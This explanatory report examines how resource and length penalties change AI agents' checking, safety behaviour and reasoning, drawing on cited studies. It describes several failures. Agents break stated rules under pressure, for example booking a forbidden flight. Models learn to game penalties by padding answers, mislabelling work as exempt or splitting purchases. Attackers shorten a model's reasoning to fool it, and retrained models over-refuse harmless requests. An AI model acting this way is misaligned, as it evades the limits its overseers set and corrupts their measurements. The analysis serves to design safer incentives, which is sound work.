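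Wasted reasoning is hard to identify by reading the text. In one chain of thought the researchers examined, the word "Wait" near the beginning introduced a useful correction. Much later, the model used the same word to reopen a step it had already confirmed, which wasted about 700 tokens. The researchers also tried training models to imitate solutions with the apparent waste edited out. This didn't work, and they suspect the edits had removed corrections that later steps depended on.

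#### A length penalty that encouraged more thinking

A length penalty can help a model learn to reason. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on open-ended requests such as writing tasks, with another model grading the results. Such graders tend to favour long answers, so the models padded their answers, while the amount of thinking beforehand hardly changed.

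The researchers penalised answers longer than 1,024 tokens, and separately penalised answers more than 512 tokens longer than the thinking before them. Thinking and answers then grew longer together, and the final answers were shorter than without these penalties.

This is evidence that a penalty can remove waste, but we can learn little from it about resource penalties in general. A model could reduce the second part of the penalty by thinking more, so the penalty discouraged one kind of token and encouraged another. The researchers compared only the length of the text with and without the penalty, so although their models did well on many tests, we can't tell how much of that was due to the penalty.

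### Telling removed waste from blocked work

An operator can find out what a penalty has done by again running penalized and unpenalized copies on the same tasks, this time sorting the tasks by how often the unpenalized copy succeeds. The copies' training should differ only in the penalty. If the penalized copy uses fewer resources and succeeds as often even on the hardest tasks, the penalty has mostly removed waste. If it succeeds less often, mainly on the hard tasks, the penalty is blocking work that those tasks need. The test should also include easy tasks, some of them of kinds left out of training, because the plain length penalty did the most damage on those.

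Average resource use can be misleading. Suppose an unpenalised agent completes 100 tasks, using 5 units on each of 60 easy ones and 17.5 on each of 40 hard ones, for a total of 1,000. A penalised agent also completes the easy tasks at 5 units each but gives up on every hard task after 1 unit, for a total of 340. Its total use is 66 per cent lower, and its use per completed task is about 5.7 units instead of 10. Yet it is no more efficient on any task, because the whole reduction comes from giving up on the hard ones. An operator would see this by comparing the two agents on the 60 tasks that both completed.

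Several warning signs are worth checking for:

- The system does nothing, or does the least that counts as an attempt. The penalty may not be the cause, because other parts of a score can reward idling. Li and colleagues had to add a bonus for finishing, since their robot earned points for every moment it stayed upright and could do well by lingering near the goal. If the unpenalized copy idles as well, the fault lies elsewhere.
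- The system stops early on tasks that the unpenalized copy goes on to finish. These tasks give the most direct count of blocked work.
- Success holds up only under a loose definition. When Li and colleagues counted every robot that got near the goal, success rose by as much as 6.3 times, and many of the extra "successes" were robots that had fallen over or were still rotating.
- Resource use goes up while success goes down. Zeng, Hua and colleagues found that too much pressure to be brief can push a model into repeating itself, so its answers get longer as its accuracy collapses. An operator who watches only for shrinking answers would miss this.

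The operator should also test penalties somewhat stronger than the one they plan to use, because Li and colleagues' results at weights of 4 and 6 showed no sign of the collapse that occurred at 8.

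## Whether the penalty removes checking and other caution

A resource penalty easily discourages checking. Every check uses resources, but a check helps only when there is an error to find. An agent that stops checking will therefore look more efficient until it makes an error that a check would have caught.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

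Suppose an agent prepares payments to a firm's suppliers. Two per cent of the payments contain an error, a recheck catches 80 per cent of errors, and each error that gets through costs the firm $10,000. Rechecking a payment therefore saves the firm an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $160. The recheck costs $40 in computing and staff time, so the firm gains an average of $120 per payment rechecked.

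A resource penalty with λ = 4 takes a further $4 off the agent's score for each dollar of resources. The recheck then lowers the score by $200, its ordinary $40 cost plus a $160 penalty. The recheck is worth only $160, so the agent skips it. The firm saves $40 but loses $160, so it is $120 worse off on average. About 16 more errors get through per 1,000 payments. The blocking threshold is 120/40 = 3, so the agent skips the recheck at any λ above 3.

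If the agent can tell risky payments from safe ones, the penalty changes which ones it checks. A recheck really costs $40, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 0.5 per cent. The penalty makes it appear to cost $200, so the agent rechecks only when it puts the chance above 2.5 per cent, and payments between the two thresholds go out unchecked. Overconfidence makes this worse, because an agent that puts the chance at 0.4 per cent when it is really 2 per cent will skip the recheck even without the penalty.

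By the same rule, some checking is wasteful. After one recheck, about 0.4 per cent of payments still contain an error. A second recheck would cost $40 and be worth $32 if it caught the same share of the remaining errors. It would probably be worth less, because repeating the same method tends to miss the same errors. The agent should skip it because of its ordinary cost, even without a penalty. False alarms also reduce the value of a check. If the recheck wrongly holds up 5 per cent of the correct payments, and each delay costs $500, the gain from the first recheck falls from $120 to about $95.

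Researchers who study how much a system should compute before acting use a similar rule. They define the value of computation as the expected gain from a further calculation minus the loss from the time and resources it uses. That value can be positive only if the result could change what the system does. If the payments will go out at noon whatever the recheck finds, and nobody can recall them, the recheck has no value even if it finds many errors.

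Evaluating every possible sequence of calculations would take a lot of computing, so a practical system may judge one step at a time. This undervalues checks that come in stages. Suppose the recheck has two halves that cost $20 each. The first shows only that a batch contains an error somewhere, and the second finds the payment at fault. Neither half prevents a loss by itself, so an agent that looks only one step ahead counts the first half as $20 spent for no gain and never starts. A resource penalty lowers the estimated value of that first half further.

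#### When somebody else bears the loss

So far the firm has borne the whole $10,000 loss, and the agent's score has counted all of it. Suppose instead that the suppliers bear most of the loss and the firm pays only $1,000 in compensation. If the score counts only the firm's money, the recheck is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $16 to the agent. That is less than the recheck's $40 cost, so the agent skips it even when λ is zero.

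If the firm bears half the loss, the agent values the recheck at $80, and any λ above 1 is enough to stop the agent from rechecking. A smaller penalty can therefore block a check when more of its benefit goes to people the score doesn't count.

An operator who finds that an agent has stopped checking should run it again with the penalty weight λ set to zero. If the checks come back, the penalty removed them. If they don't, the problem is in the objective, and lowering the penalty will not fix it.

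### Fewer rechecks in shorter reasoning

Reasoning models do much of their checking in writing, so a length penalty applies to their checks along with everything else. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, counted what happened to the checks. They trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on mathematics problems. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, and the training subtracted

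λ × max(0, length/target − 1)

The target was 4,000 tokens. With λ at 0.1, a correct answer of 8,000 tokens scores 0.9 and one of 16,000 tokens scores 0.7. An answer below 4,000 tokens loses nothing. Training raised λ when answers averaged more than the target and lowered it when they averaged less.

On two sets of hard competition problems, the average response shrank from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. Phrases that signal rechecking, such as "double-check", "re-evaluate" and "wait", fell from 9.38 per response to 3.62. Li, Ma and colleagues interpret this as the model cutting excessive self-checking while keeping the checks it needed.

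Some evidence suggests that the lost rechecks were not catching many errors. The model answered about as many problems correctly as before. The penalty also seems to have faded during training, with λ close to zero by about step 450, yet the rechecking phrases rose only from 3.62 to 3.69. If the lost rechecks had been catching many errors, training should have tended to restore them once the penalty was small.

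After training with the penalty, the model wrote less overall, including fewer rechecks, but the rate of rechecking phrases barely changed, from about 0.56 per thousand tokens to 0.58. Planning words, such as "first" and "step", became less frequent, falling from about 1.8 per thousand tokens to 1.5.

But the number of rechecks per problem still fell by about 60 per cent. Rechecks were counted by phrases such as "wait", which doesn't separate useful rechecks from wasteful ones or show what the lost ones would have caught. The setting also favoured checks, because a recheck that corrects a mathematics answer raises the model's own score. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect the model to keep a check that protects somebody else.

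An operator can test this by planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many it catches with and without the penalty. Suppose the payment agent catches 80 of 100 planted errors without the penalty and 50 with it. At a real error rate of 2 per cent and a loss of $10,000 per error, the drop costs 0.02 × 0.3 × $10,000 = $60 per payment. The rechecks cost only $40 without the penalty, so no saving on them could make up for the loss. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and some should hurt only outsiders.

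### Caution that the training score leaves out

Developers who train models to reason briefly usually reward correct answers to mathematics or science questions. Such training doesn't reward refusing a dangerous request or admitting that a question has no answer. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether shortening models' reasoning makes them lose this kind of caution.

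One study compared several shortened versions of Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, with the original on tests including HarmBench and AgentHarm. HarmBench consists of 400 requests for harmful material, and a second model judges whether each response is safe. AgentHarm consists of harmful tasks that take several steps with tools.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses on HarmBench (%) | Average tokens on HarmBench | Harmful tasks completed on AgentHarm (%) |
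|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 682 | 55.5 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8 | 553 | 61.7 |
| L1-Max | 58.0 | 505 | 61.3 |
| Told to be concise | 63.0 | 880 | 52.0 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 500 | 54.3 |
| Trained on preferences for short answers | 65.0 | 648 | 55.4 |

The two L1 versions come closest to a resource penalty. Their training rewards a correct answer and penalises the model for missing the length the user asks for. Out of 400 responses, L1-Exact gave about 40 more unsafe ones than the original model, and it also completed more of the harmful tasks.

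Length alone can't explain the loss. TokenSkip, a method that leaves out less important tokens, produced shorter responses than L1-Exact and lost only 3.5 points. When told to be concise, the original model gave longer responses to harmful requests and still lost 5.8 points.

The effect also varies by model. L1-Exact training hardly changed how DeepScaleR-1.5B, a smaller model, responded to harmful requests. But its recognition of questions that could not be answered from the source text fell from 51.0 to 34.6 per cent. On Qwen3-8B, the same training slightly improved this recognition, from 75.8 to 79.0 per cent. An operator who tested only one kind of caution could easily miss a loss in another.

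Zeng, Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Retraining may overwrite what the model learned in its safety training, or shorter reasoning may give the model less chance to notice that a request is harmful. Their comparison can't show which is right, because it has no version that received the same mathematics training without the length control. Part of the ten-point loss might have happened without that control. The version told to be concise needed no retraining, so overwriting can't explain its loss.

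#### Shortening that kept more of the caution

Zeng, Chen and colleagues also trained their own version on pairs of answers in which the shorter one had the higher rating. Its reasoning was 19.3 per cent shorter on two sets of mathematics problems, with no loss of accuracy, but 4.5 and 6.7 per cent longer on two harder sets. Safe responses on HarmBench fell by 3.8 points. Although the researchers call the method "alignment-aware", they selected the pairs from two general collections of rated answers for brevity and quality, not for safety.

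On another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the same method raised safe responses from 71.5 to 82.2 per cent while cutting their average length from 1,378 tokens to 376. Large cuts in text can therefore accompany more refusals. A model that refused every request would score 100 per cent on HarmBench, so a higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement. The study did not measure how often the shortened models refused harmless requests.

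That omission can matter a lot. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested two versions of a model that other researchers had retrained for safety. Both refused far more of the harmful requests than the original did, but they also refused 41.2 and 36.4 per cent of a set of harmless requests, compared with 1.6 per cent for the original.

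#### Putting safety into the score

If a model loses caution because caution doesn't affect its score, a developer can try adding safe behaviour to the score while keeping the limit on length. Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, did this with L1 models of two sizes. The models had done poorly on 60 requests written to get round a model's safety training. The researchers expected this because L1's training had covered only mathematics and science. They trained the models further with a score that combined safe responses with keeping to a requested length.

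The retrained models gave safer responses, and did better when asked for longer ones. This is encouraging evidence that a model can learn to be both brief and careful, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers used Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, to score responses in both training and testing. Some of the improvement may come from learning what Llama Guard labels as safe.

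A developer can also store a model's internal numbers less precisely, which saves computing without shortening the text. Balaji and colleagues normally used 16 bits for each number. Cutting this to 8 lowered the share of safe responses by 3 to 7 per cent. Cutting it to 4, with reasoning limited to 512 tokens, lowered the share from 40 per cent of the 60 requests to 10 per cent. A team whose budget covers memory or processor time should therefore repeat its safety tests after any such saving, because the length of the model's reasoning would not reveal the loss.

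### Time to notice a problem

A model can't refuse a request for being harmful unless it detects the harm. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues studied requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the reader combines information from different parts of a long document. They tested OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, an open model that lets the user choose low, medium or high reasoning effort.

| Surrounding text | Safe at low effort (%) | Safe at medium effort (%) | Safe at high effort (%) |
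|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 91 | 92 |
| 64,000 tokens | 12 | 40 | 63 |

Going from medium to high effort made almost no difference when there was no surrounding text, but it added 23 points in the long documents. The scoring was also lenient, since a response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest possible score for fulfilling the harmful purpose.

A smaller model in the same family, GPT-oss-20b, shows more closely what the extra reasoning does. The researchers read its reasoning on documents of 16,000 tokens and sorted the failures into two kinds:

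| Effort | Average reasoning (characters) | Safe responses (%) | Did not recognise the harm (%) | Gave a warning but helped anyway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7 | 72.7 | 20.3 |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60 | 21.7 | 17.7 |
| High | 3,884 | 76 | 13.0 | 10.0 |

Most of the improvement came from recognising the harm. When the researchers gave the model harmless versions of the same puzzles, hidden in documents of 64,000 tokens, it put the pieces together correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, but it responded safely to the harmful versions only 40 to 53 per cent of the time. The model could complete the task without checking whether it should, and a penalty on length could remove that kind of check without lowering the task score.

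The first 1,600 or so extra characters raised the share of safe responses by 53 percentage points, and the next 1,900 raised it by 16. A mild penalty that moved the model from high to medium effort would do limited damage, but a stronger one that moved it to low effort would remove nearly all of its caution. As with the payment recheck, whether the last 16 points justify the extra computing depends on how much harm they prevent.

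The user changes the effort setting while the trained model stays the same, so differences between settings can't come from retraining that overwrote something. But the setting is not a resource penalty. It may affect more than the time spent thinking, and a model trained under a penalty might learn to use its few tokens differently. The retrained L1 models suggest that such a model can learn to use them for safety if the score counts safety.

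### Whether more computing makes models safer

If more reasoning makes models safer in general, any penalty on reasoning is suspect. The best-known evidence that it does is an OpenAI paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which tested two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The models used different amounts of computing while people and programs tried to make them misbehave. They had no special training against these attacks.

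In many of the tests, the attacks' success rate approached zero as the models used more computing. One test gave a model a question and a web page that contained both the answer and hostile instructions. With enough computing, the model nearly always ignored those instructions.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing how much computing it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of computing and 22.6 at the highest. The averages at the three levels in between were all close to 16, so the evidence for a steady improvement is weak. When the researchers retried attacks that had succeeded at other levels, 36 per cent worked at the lowest level and 19 per cent at the highest. Most of that drop came by the third of the five levels.

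More computation did not clearly help with some requests for harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity: a question about online privacy, for example, can come from someone with bad intentions or from anyone else, and thinking longer won't reveal which. This fits the value of computation, since more thinking can't help when there is nothing further to find. It also fits the results for GPT-oss-120b, which gained most from extra effort when the harm was not obvious.

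OpenAI's researchers also found that an attacker can try to make a model think less, which makes it easier to fool. The attack was much more effective against o1-mini than against o1-preview. They note that a monitor could catch it by looking for unusually short reasoning. A strong length penalty would weaken that defence by making short reasoning normal. It would also leave the model closer to the state the attacker wants, for every user and all the time.

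#### When other people can see the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test on 12 open models. They varied the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut each model off at the limit and prompted it to continue if it stopped sooner.

The results for final answers alone mostly agreed with OpenAI's. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35 per cent of the time at the lowest reasoning limit and about 75 per cent at the highest. It also kept a secret more often, with the rate rising from about 60 per cent to 80. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often the models refused plainly harmful requests.

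They then judged the reasoning itself, and the effect reversed. For the model R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the planted instructions fell from about 90 per cent at 100 tokens to under 20 per cent at 16,000. Its reasoning also became much more likely to reveal a secret. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20 to 40 points.

Wu and colleagues explain this with simple probability. If each token carries at least a small chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that it happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

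1 − (1 − p)^L

Suppose p is one in 10,000 for every token. The chance of a revealing passage is then about 1 per cent in 100 tokens and about 80 per cent in 16,000. The real risk surely varies from token to token, but adding tokens to a text can't reduce the number of revealing passages already in it.

The two sets of results are compatible because one concerns the answer and the other concerns the reasoning. A model may write down a secret while reasoning and then correctly leave it out of the answer. The longer reasoning has helped if nobody else sees it, but it reveals the secret if the attacker can read it. Wu and colleagues caution that a worse score for the reasoning doesn't always mean more danger in practice, since this depends on what the attacker wants.

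A length penalty could therefore make a system safer when its reasoning is public. Hiding the reasoning would address the same problem without removing any checks, but it may not be enough for an agent. Some models use tools in the middle of their reasoning, so a bad idea can lead to an action before the model reconsiders it. An attacker may also be able to coax a model into repeating its hidden reasoning. In those cases, the operator has to weigh the errors that longer reasoning would correct against the extra chances it gives the model to do something wrong.

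### Agents that break rules under pressure

A resource penalty might also lead an agent to break a rule it would normally follow, because following rules takes time and money. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, provide some related evidence. They gave agents tasks such as planning a trip and rules to obey, then made some of the tasks urgent and hard or impossible to complete within the rules.

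In one case, a traveller had to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, and a rule forbade air travel. The agent searched for trains and found the fastest would arrive five hours late. After several more attempts, it decided to book a flight as an exception. In a version without the urgency, the agent explained that no permitted route would arrive in time.

The drop in rule-following varied a lot between models. Each figure in this table runs from 0 to 1:

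| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goals achieved, low pressure | Goals achieved, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.609 | 0.690 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.663 | 0.585 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | 0.481 | 0.500 |

GPT-4o followed fewer rules and achieved more of its goals, which would count as an improvement in an evaluation that measured only goals. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest drop in rule-following, also achieved less, so breaking rules doesn't always help a model achieve its goals. All three are older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

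These results don't show what a resource penalty does, because the agent faced no penalty for using resources. The pressure came from urgent wording and from tasks that the agent could not complete within the rules. Jiang and Tang list tight budgets and deadlines among the sources of pressure, and give the example of an agent with too few steps left to finish its safety checks. But they did not test how much of the effect came from scarcity alone.

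A hard cap is probably the closest comparison. A penalty makes the permitted route less attractive, while a cap can rule it out. If looking up a supplier's bank details properly takes ten steps and the cap allows five, the agent must either leave the payment unfinished or skip part of the procedure. An operator who uses a cap should therefore set it high enough for the agent to do the task carefully, and should accept stopping to report a problem as a valid result.

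When Jiang and Tang had GPT-4o look for violations in its own plan before acting, its rule-following still fell from 0.709 to 0.529 under pressure, slightly more than it fell without this step. They think the model used the extra reasoning to justify what it was going to do anyway. If so, that reasoning was a poor check, and a penalty that removed it would have done no harm.

In another test, the part of the agent that makes decisions did not see the urgent messages and failed attempts. This reduced GPT-4o's drop in rule-following under high pressure from 0.166 to 0.146. Qwen3-32B's drop shrank from 0.130 to 0.047, but two-thirds of that change came from a lower score under low pressure. Its score under high pressure rose only from 0.328 to 0.354.

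### Effective checks that use very little

Some of the most useful checks need no reasoning from the model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a customer service agent for a simulated airline. The airline's software carries out any properly written command, even one that company policy forbids. If the agent cancels a booking that the customer has no right to cancel, the software reports no error. With a small model, GPT-4o-mini, 78 per cent of the observed failures were silent in this way.

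They added four short programs that read the airline's records before the agent changes anything. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow, and another blocks any change to the number of passengers. When a program blocks a command, it returns the reason, and the agent can try something else. The programs make no calls to a language model, so each check needs only a quick database lookup.

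With these checks, the agent completed 42.0 per cent of its tasks, compared with 29.6 per cent without them. A second set of 750 runs gave almost the same gain. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts at 26 per cent of the tasks with the checks, compared with 8 per cent without them. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, although the researchers ran that test only once.

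Despite its title, the paper did not test whether the agent could reason less. It found that a good check need not use much reasoning. If a lookup that costs a tenth of a cent did the same work as the $40 recheck of a payment, its blocking threshold would be about 160,000 instead of 3, and no plausible λ would block it. In the airline experiment, the agent couldn't have skipped the checks because they ran outside the agent.

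The checks weren't equally good. The researchers looked at what each one had blocked across their runs, including runs with a fifth check that they left out of the final four:

| Check | Times it blocked a command | Times it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 |
| Reading a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Economy fare rules (not in the final four) | 18 | 15 |
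| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the cancellation check. The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42, so it mostly blocked changes the agent should have made. A check that uses almost no resources can still do a lot of damage through false alarms, and a resource penalty would not discourage it.

The cancellation check worked well because the airline's records show whether a cancellation is allowed. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The agents handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the check, and at most once without it. Thinking longer about the customer's story might not have helped, since the answer was in the database.

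The benefit disappears where the software already enforces the rules. In a simulated shop whose tools reject forbidden commands, similar checks slightly lowered the agent's success rate, from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent, mainly because one check contained a bug. The method also works only for rules that a program can apply to a record. A program can look up whether a ticket is refundable, but no lookup would have revealed the harmful purposes spread through those long documents. An agent has to reason to find those, so a penalty on its reasoning still applies in full.

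## Redesigning the penalty so that harmless actions pass

Lowering λ lets through harmful actions as well as harmless ones. A designer can instead keep λ fixed and change what the penalty applies to. Seven such changes are worth considering, and most of them can be combined. Each one also gives the agent an incentive to make ordinary work look exempt. The agent can learn to do this without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including mislabelled work that nobody catches.

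### Charging less for isolated computation

The operator sets up a machine, verifies that it is isolated, and then applies no penalty, or a reduced one, to computing done there. This allows the delivery firm's route search and action B in the six-action table, an isolated search worth $500 that any λ above 0.5 would otherwise block.

A meter already records how much computing the machine does, so the new information is evidence that the machine is isolated and that nobody else needed it. The operator should retest the isolation whenever somebody changes the setup.

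An agent could exploit the exemption by doing all its planning on the exempt machine. For example, it could work out there how to word a misleading email to 10,000 customers, then send the email using almost no resources. The exemption should therefore cover only the computing, and a separate rule should govern what leaves the machine. The delivery firm could accept only a list of stops in a fixed format. A cap on total hours would keep the agent from occupying the machine indefinitely.

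Counting isolated computing at a reduced rate allows nearly as many harmless actions as not counting it at all, and it keeps some penalty in place in case the isolation is imperfect. If B's $1,000 of computing counts as $100, its blocking threshold rises from 0.5 to 5, far above the 0.133 needed to stop F, the purchase of scarce capacity.

### Charging a refundable payment for what it really costs

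The designer can count a refundable payment as the sum of its lost interest, any cancellation fee and the expected loss, as in the earlier calculation for the conference deposit. Suppose action C, the $2,000 reservation, lasts 30 days. At 6 per cent a year the lost interest is about $10, and a 1.5 per cent chance of losing the whole sum adds $30. C then counts as $40, and its blocking threshold rises from 0.15 to 7.5.

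The operator should take the refund terms from the contract and estimate the risk from records of past cancellations, because the agent has an incentive to report every payment as refundable.

The designer could avoid forecasting the risk by penalizing the agent for the full $2,000 at once and removing the penalty if the money is refunded. An agent that expects a refund 98.5 per cent of the time would then expect 1.5 per cent of the penalty on average. But it would also have a reason to cancel bookings that somebody needs, much as Krakovna and colleagues' agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its points. Awarding the points when the event takes place, rather than when the agent makes the booking, would remove that reason.

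Under either version, fifty reservations at $40 each count for only $2,000, the same as one reservation did before the discount. The discount therefore needs a limit on the number of open bookings.

The discount can also let F pass. If the scarce capacity is cancellable and its $3,000 price counts as $60, F's threshold rises from 0.133 to about 6.7. At λ = 1, the agent would buy the capacity and cause $900 of harm, mostly to people who then couldn't get any. The discount should apply only to things that other buyers can easily find elsewhere.

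### A separate allowance for checks

An agent with a single budget for everything must give up other work to make a check. A separate allowance for checks removes this trade-off by exempting them from the penalty up to a set dollar amount. With an allowance of $400, action D, the extra checks, incurs no penalty.

The training of reasoning models offers precedents. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025), a survey of ways to shorten reasoning, describes a method called Elastic Reasoning that gives the thinking and the final solution separate budgets. Another method in the survey, REA-RL, penalises a model for reflecting too little, as measured by the density of certain keywords.

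An agent could exploit the allowance by labeling other work as checking. With the keyword method, a model can write "wait" without rechecking anything, and an agent could similarly describe a search for new customers as verifying the customer list. The operator should therefore define a check by what it can do. A step might qualify if it examines finished work and can only pass that work, correct it or stop it. Under this rule, rechecking a supplier's payment counts as a check but drafting another payment doesn't. The operator can also plant errors to test the agent, since an agent that only pretends to check won't find them.

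Unused allowance should have no value to the agent. If the agent could use it for other work, every check would again reduce what was left for that work.

Removing the penalty is enough to get the agent to take D, because D adds $120 to the agent's own score. If a check protects only other people, the operator also has to count their losses in the score or run the check outside the agent, as Reddy and colleagues did for the simulated airline.

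### A free allowance before the penalty starts

The designer can also leave the first part of all resource use uncharged:

U = u − λ × max(0, C − C₀)

C₀ is the allowance, and the score falls only when use exceeds it. Zhu and Li include a training method of this kind, DAPO, which penalizes an answer only when its length comes within a set distance of the maximum. If the maximum is 16,000 tokens and the penalty applies to the last 4,000, a correct answer scores 1 at any length up to 12,000 tokens, 0.5 at 14,000 and 0 at 16,000.

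To choose C₀, the operator needs to know how much careful runs normally use. An allowance near that level exempts most small and medium actions from the penalty, but it does little for large ones. If each of the six actions has an allowance of $500, the small fix and the extra checks incur no penalty. The search's threshold rises to 1, the reservation's to 0.2, and F's to 0.16. The range of λ that stops F and lets the harmless actions pass is then 0.16 to 0.2, hardly wider than before.

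An allowance of $2,000 works much better in this example. All four harmless actions incur no penalty, and any λ above 0.4 stops F. But the allowance, like a hard cap of $2,000, works because F happens to use the most resources. That would no longer be true if the options included an isolated search costing $5,000.

An agent could get around a per-action allowance by splitting its work. For example, it could carry out F without penalty as two purchases of $1,500. A single allowance for the whole task, shared by every copy of the agent, prevents this. But early steps may use up that allowance, and checks tend to come last, which is a good reason to keep a separate allowance for checks as well.

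### Penalties that depend on difficulty or correctness

Peng and colleagues argued that a fixed penalty is too strong for hard problems and too weak for easy ones. Many developers now adjust the penalty to the problem, or apply it only to correct answers. These changes allow long work on difficult tasks, but they require several attempts at each task and a reliable way to mark them, which is available for a mathematics test but not for a conference booking. An operator with an ordinary agent would have to set the penalty using the agent's past success rate on similar tasks.

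#### How the formulas work

One of the simplest formulas in Zhu and Li's survey gives an answer a score of

1 − α × σ(z), if it is correct

0, if it is wrong

Here z is how many standard deviations longer the answer is than the model's average answer to the same question. The function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2, every correct answer scores at least 0.8, so a long correct answer can't score below a wrong one, as it can under the plain length penalty.

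Another formula in the survey, from a method called ASRR, applies no penalty until the model answers a question correctly often enough. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the strength is

β × (accuracy − τ) / (1 − τ)

where τ is the accuracy at which the penalty starts and β is its full strength. If τ is 0.5, the strength is zero at 50 per cent accuracy, half of β at 75 per cent, and β at 100 per cent.

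Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, combine both ideas. They generate eight answers to each question and add the following to the score of each correct one:

−α × (1 − e^(−αδ)) × z

In this formula, δ is the number of correct answers among the eight, and z compares the answer's length with the lengths of the correct answers only. With α set to 0.2, a correct answer one standard deviation longer than the average correct answer loses 0.066 if two of the eight are correct and 0.160 if all eight are.

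Other papers change the penalty's strength more steeply. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by the share of answers that are correct. *PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies it by 1 − cos(πρ/2), where ρ is that share. The table shows each penalty's strength as a fraction of its strength when all eight answers are correct.

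| Correct answers out of 8 | Tan and colleagues | Pardinas and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

#### Whether the adjustment helps

The cleanest comparison comes from Pardinas and colleagues, who trained a model with 15 billion parameters twice, changing only the length penalty. Both penalties had a free zone, and one also adjusted for difficulty. The model trained with the adjusted penalty solved 78.3 per cent of the AIME 2025 competition problems, compared with 71.7 per cent for the fixed penalty, and used only 2 per cent more tokens. It scored 3.1 points higher on a programming test with 6 per cent more tokens. On a science test and a general knowledge test, it scored 0.9 and 1.7 points higher, with about 28 per cent more tokens.

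Before either kind of training, the model scored 73.3 per cent on AIME, so the fixed penalty left it slightly worse than it started, even with a free zone. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 6.6 points is about two problems. But the researchers averaged over 600 attempts, and the gain appeared where the theory predicts, on the hardest group of problems, where accuracy rose from 10 to 22 per cent and the answers got longer.

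Feng and colleagues report a larger effect. When they removed the adjustment for difficulty, accuracy fell from 52.7 to 42.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 93.1 to 80.2 per cent on the easier MATH500. These drops probably overstate the benefit of the adjustment, because their version without it seems to have been unusually fragile. Another method they tested, which also used a uniform length penalty, scored 51.9 and 88.5 per cent.

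#### How a model could exploit these penalties

A model could try to make a problem look harder than it is. This is easiest when difficulty is measured by the length of the model's own answers, as *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes. If the designer keeps updating that measure during training, the model can get a lighter penalty by padding its answers. A success rate is harder to manipulate. Under Tan and colleagues' formula, deliberately getting one of eight answers wrong loses a full point and lowers the penalty on a longish correct answer only from 0.160 to 0.151. Measuring difficulty with a separate copy of the model that isn't being trained would remove even that small incentive.

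If wrong answers get a bonus for being short, the model may learn to guess quickly. *ERR+* (2026) avoids this by giving short answers a bonus only when they are correct. It penalizes long answers whether or not they are correct. It also limits how much any single answer can gain or lose, so that one extreme answer doesn't obscure the differences among the others.

The opposite mistake is to reward wrong answers for being long, in the hope of encouraging more effort. One formula in Zhu and Li's survey, from a method called DAST, does this up to a set length budget. A model that predicts its answer will be wrong could then increase its reward by padding the answer.

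If wrong answers carry no length penalty, they can grow until they reach the maximum length. Tan and colleagues subtract a point from any answer that exceeds this limit. With their full method, only one or two answers in 1,024 were overlong, compared with about 110 under ordinary training. They also found that a length penalty could push a long correct answer below the average score for its group, so that training discouraged it. To prevent this, they ensure that training always reinforces correct answers at least slightly and never reinforces wrong ones.

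#### Easy tasks with high stakes

The most serious weakness of these penalties is that an easy task can still have high stakes. An agent that gets 98 per cent of supplier payments right would face nearly the full penalty because its success rate is high, even though each recheck of a payment saves the firm $120 on average.

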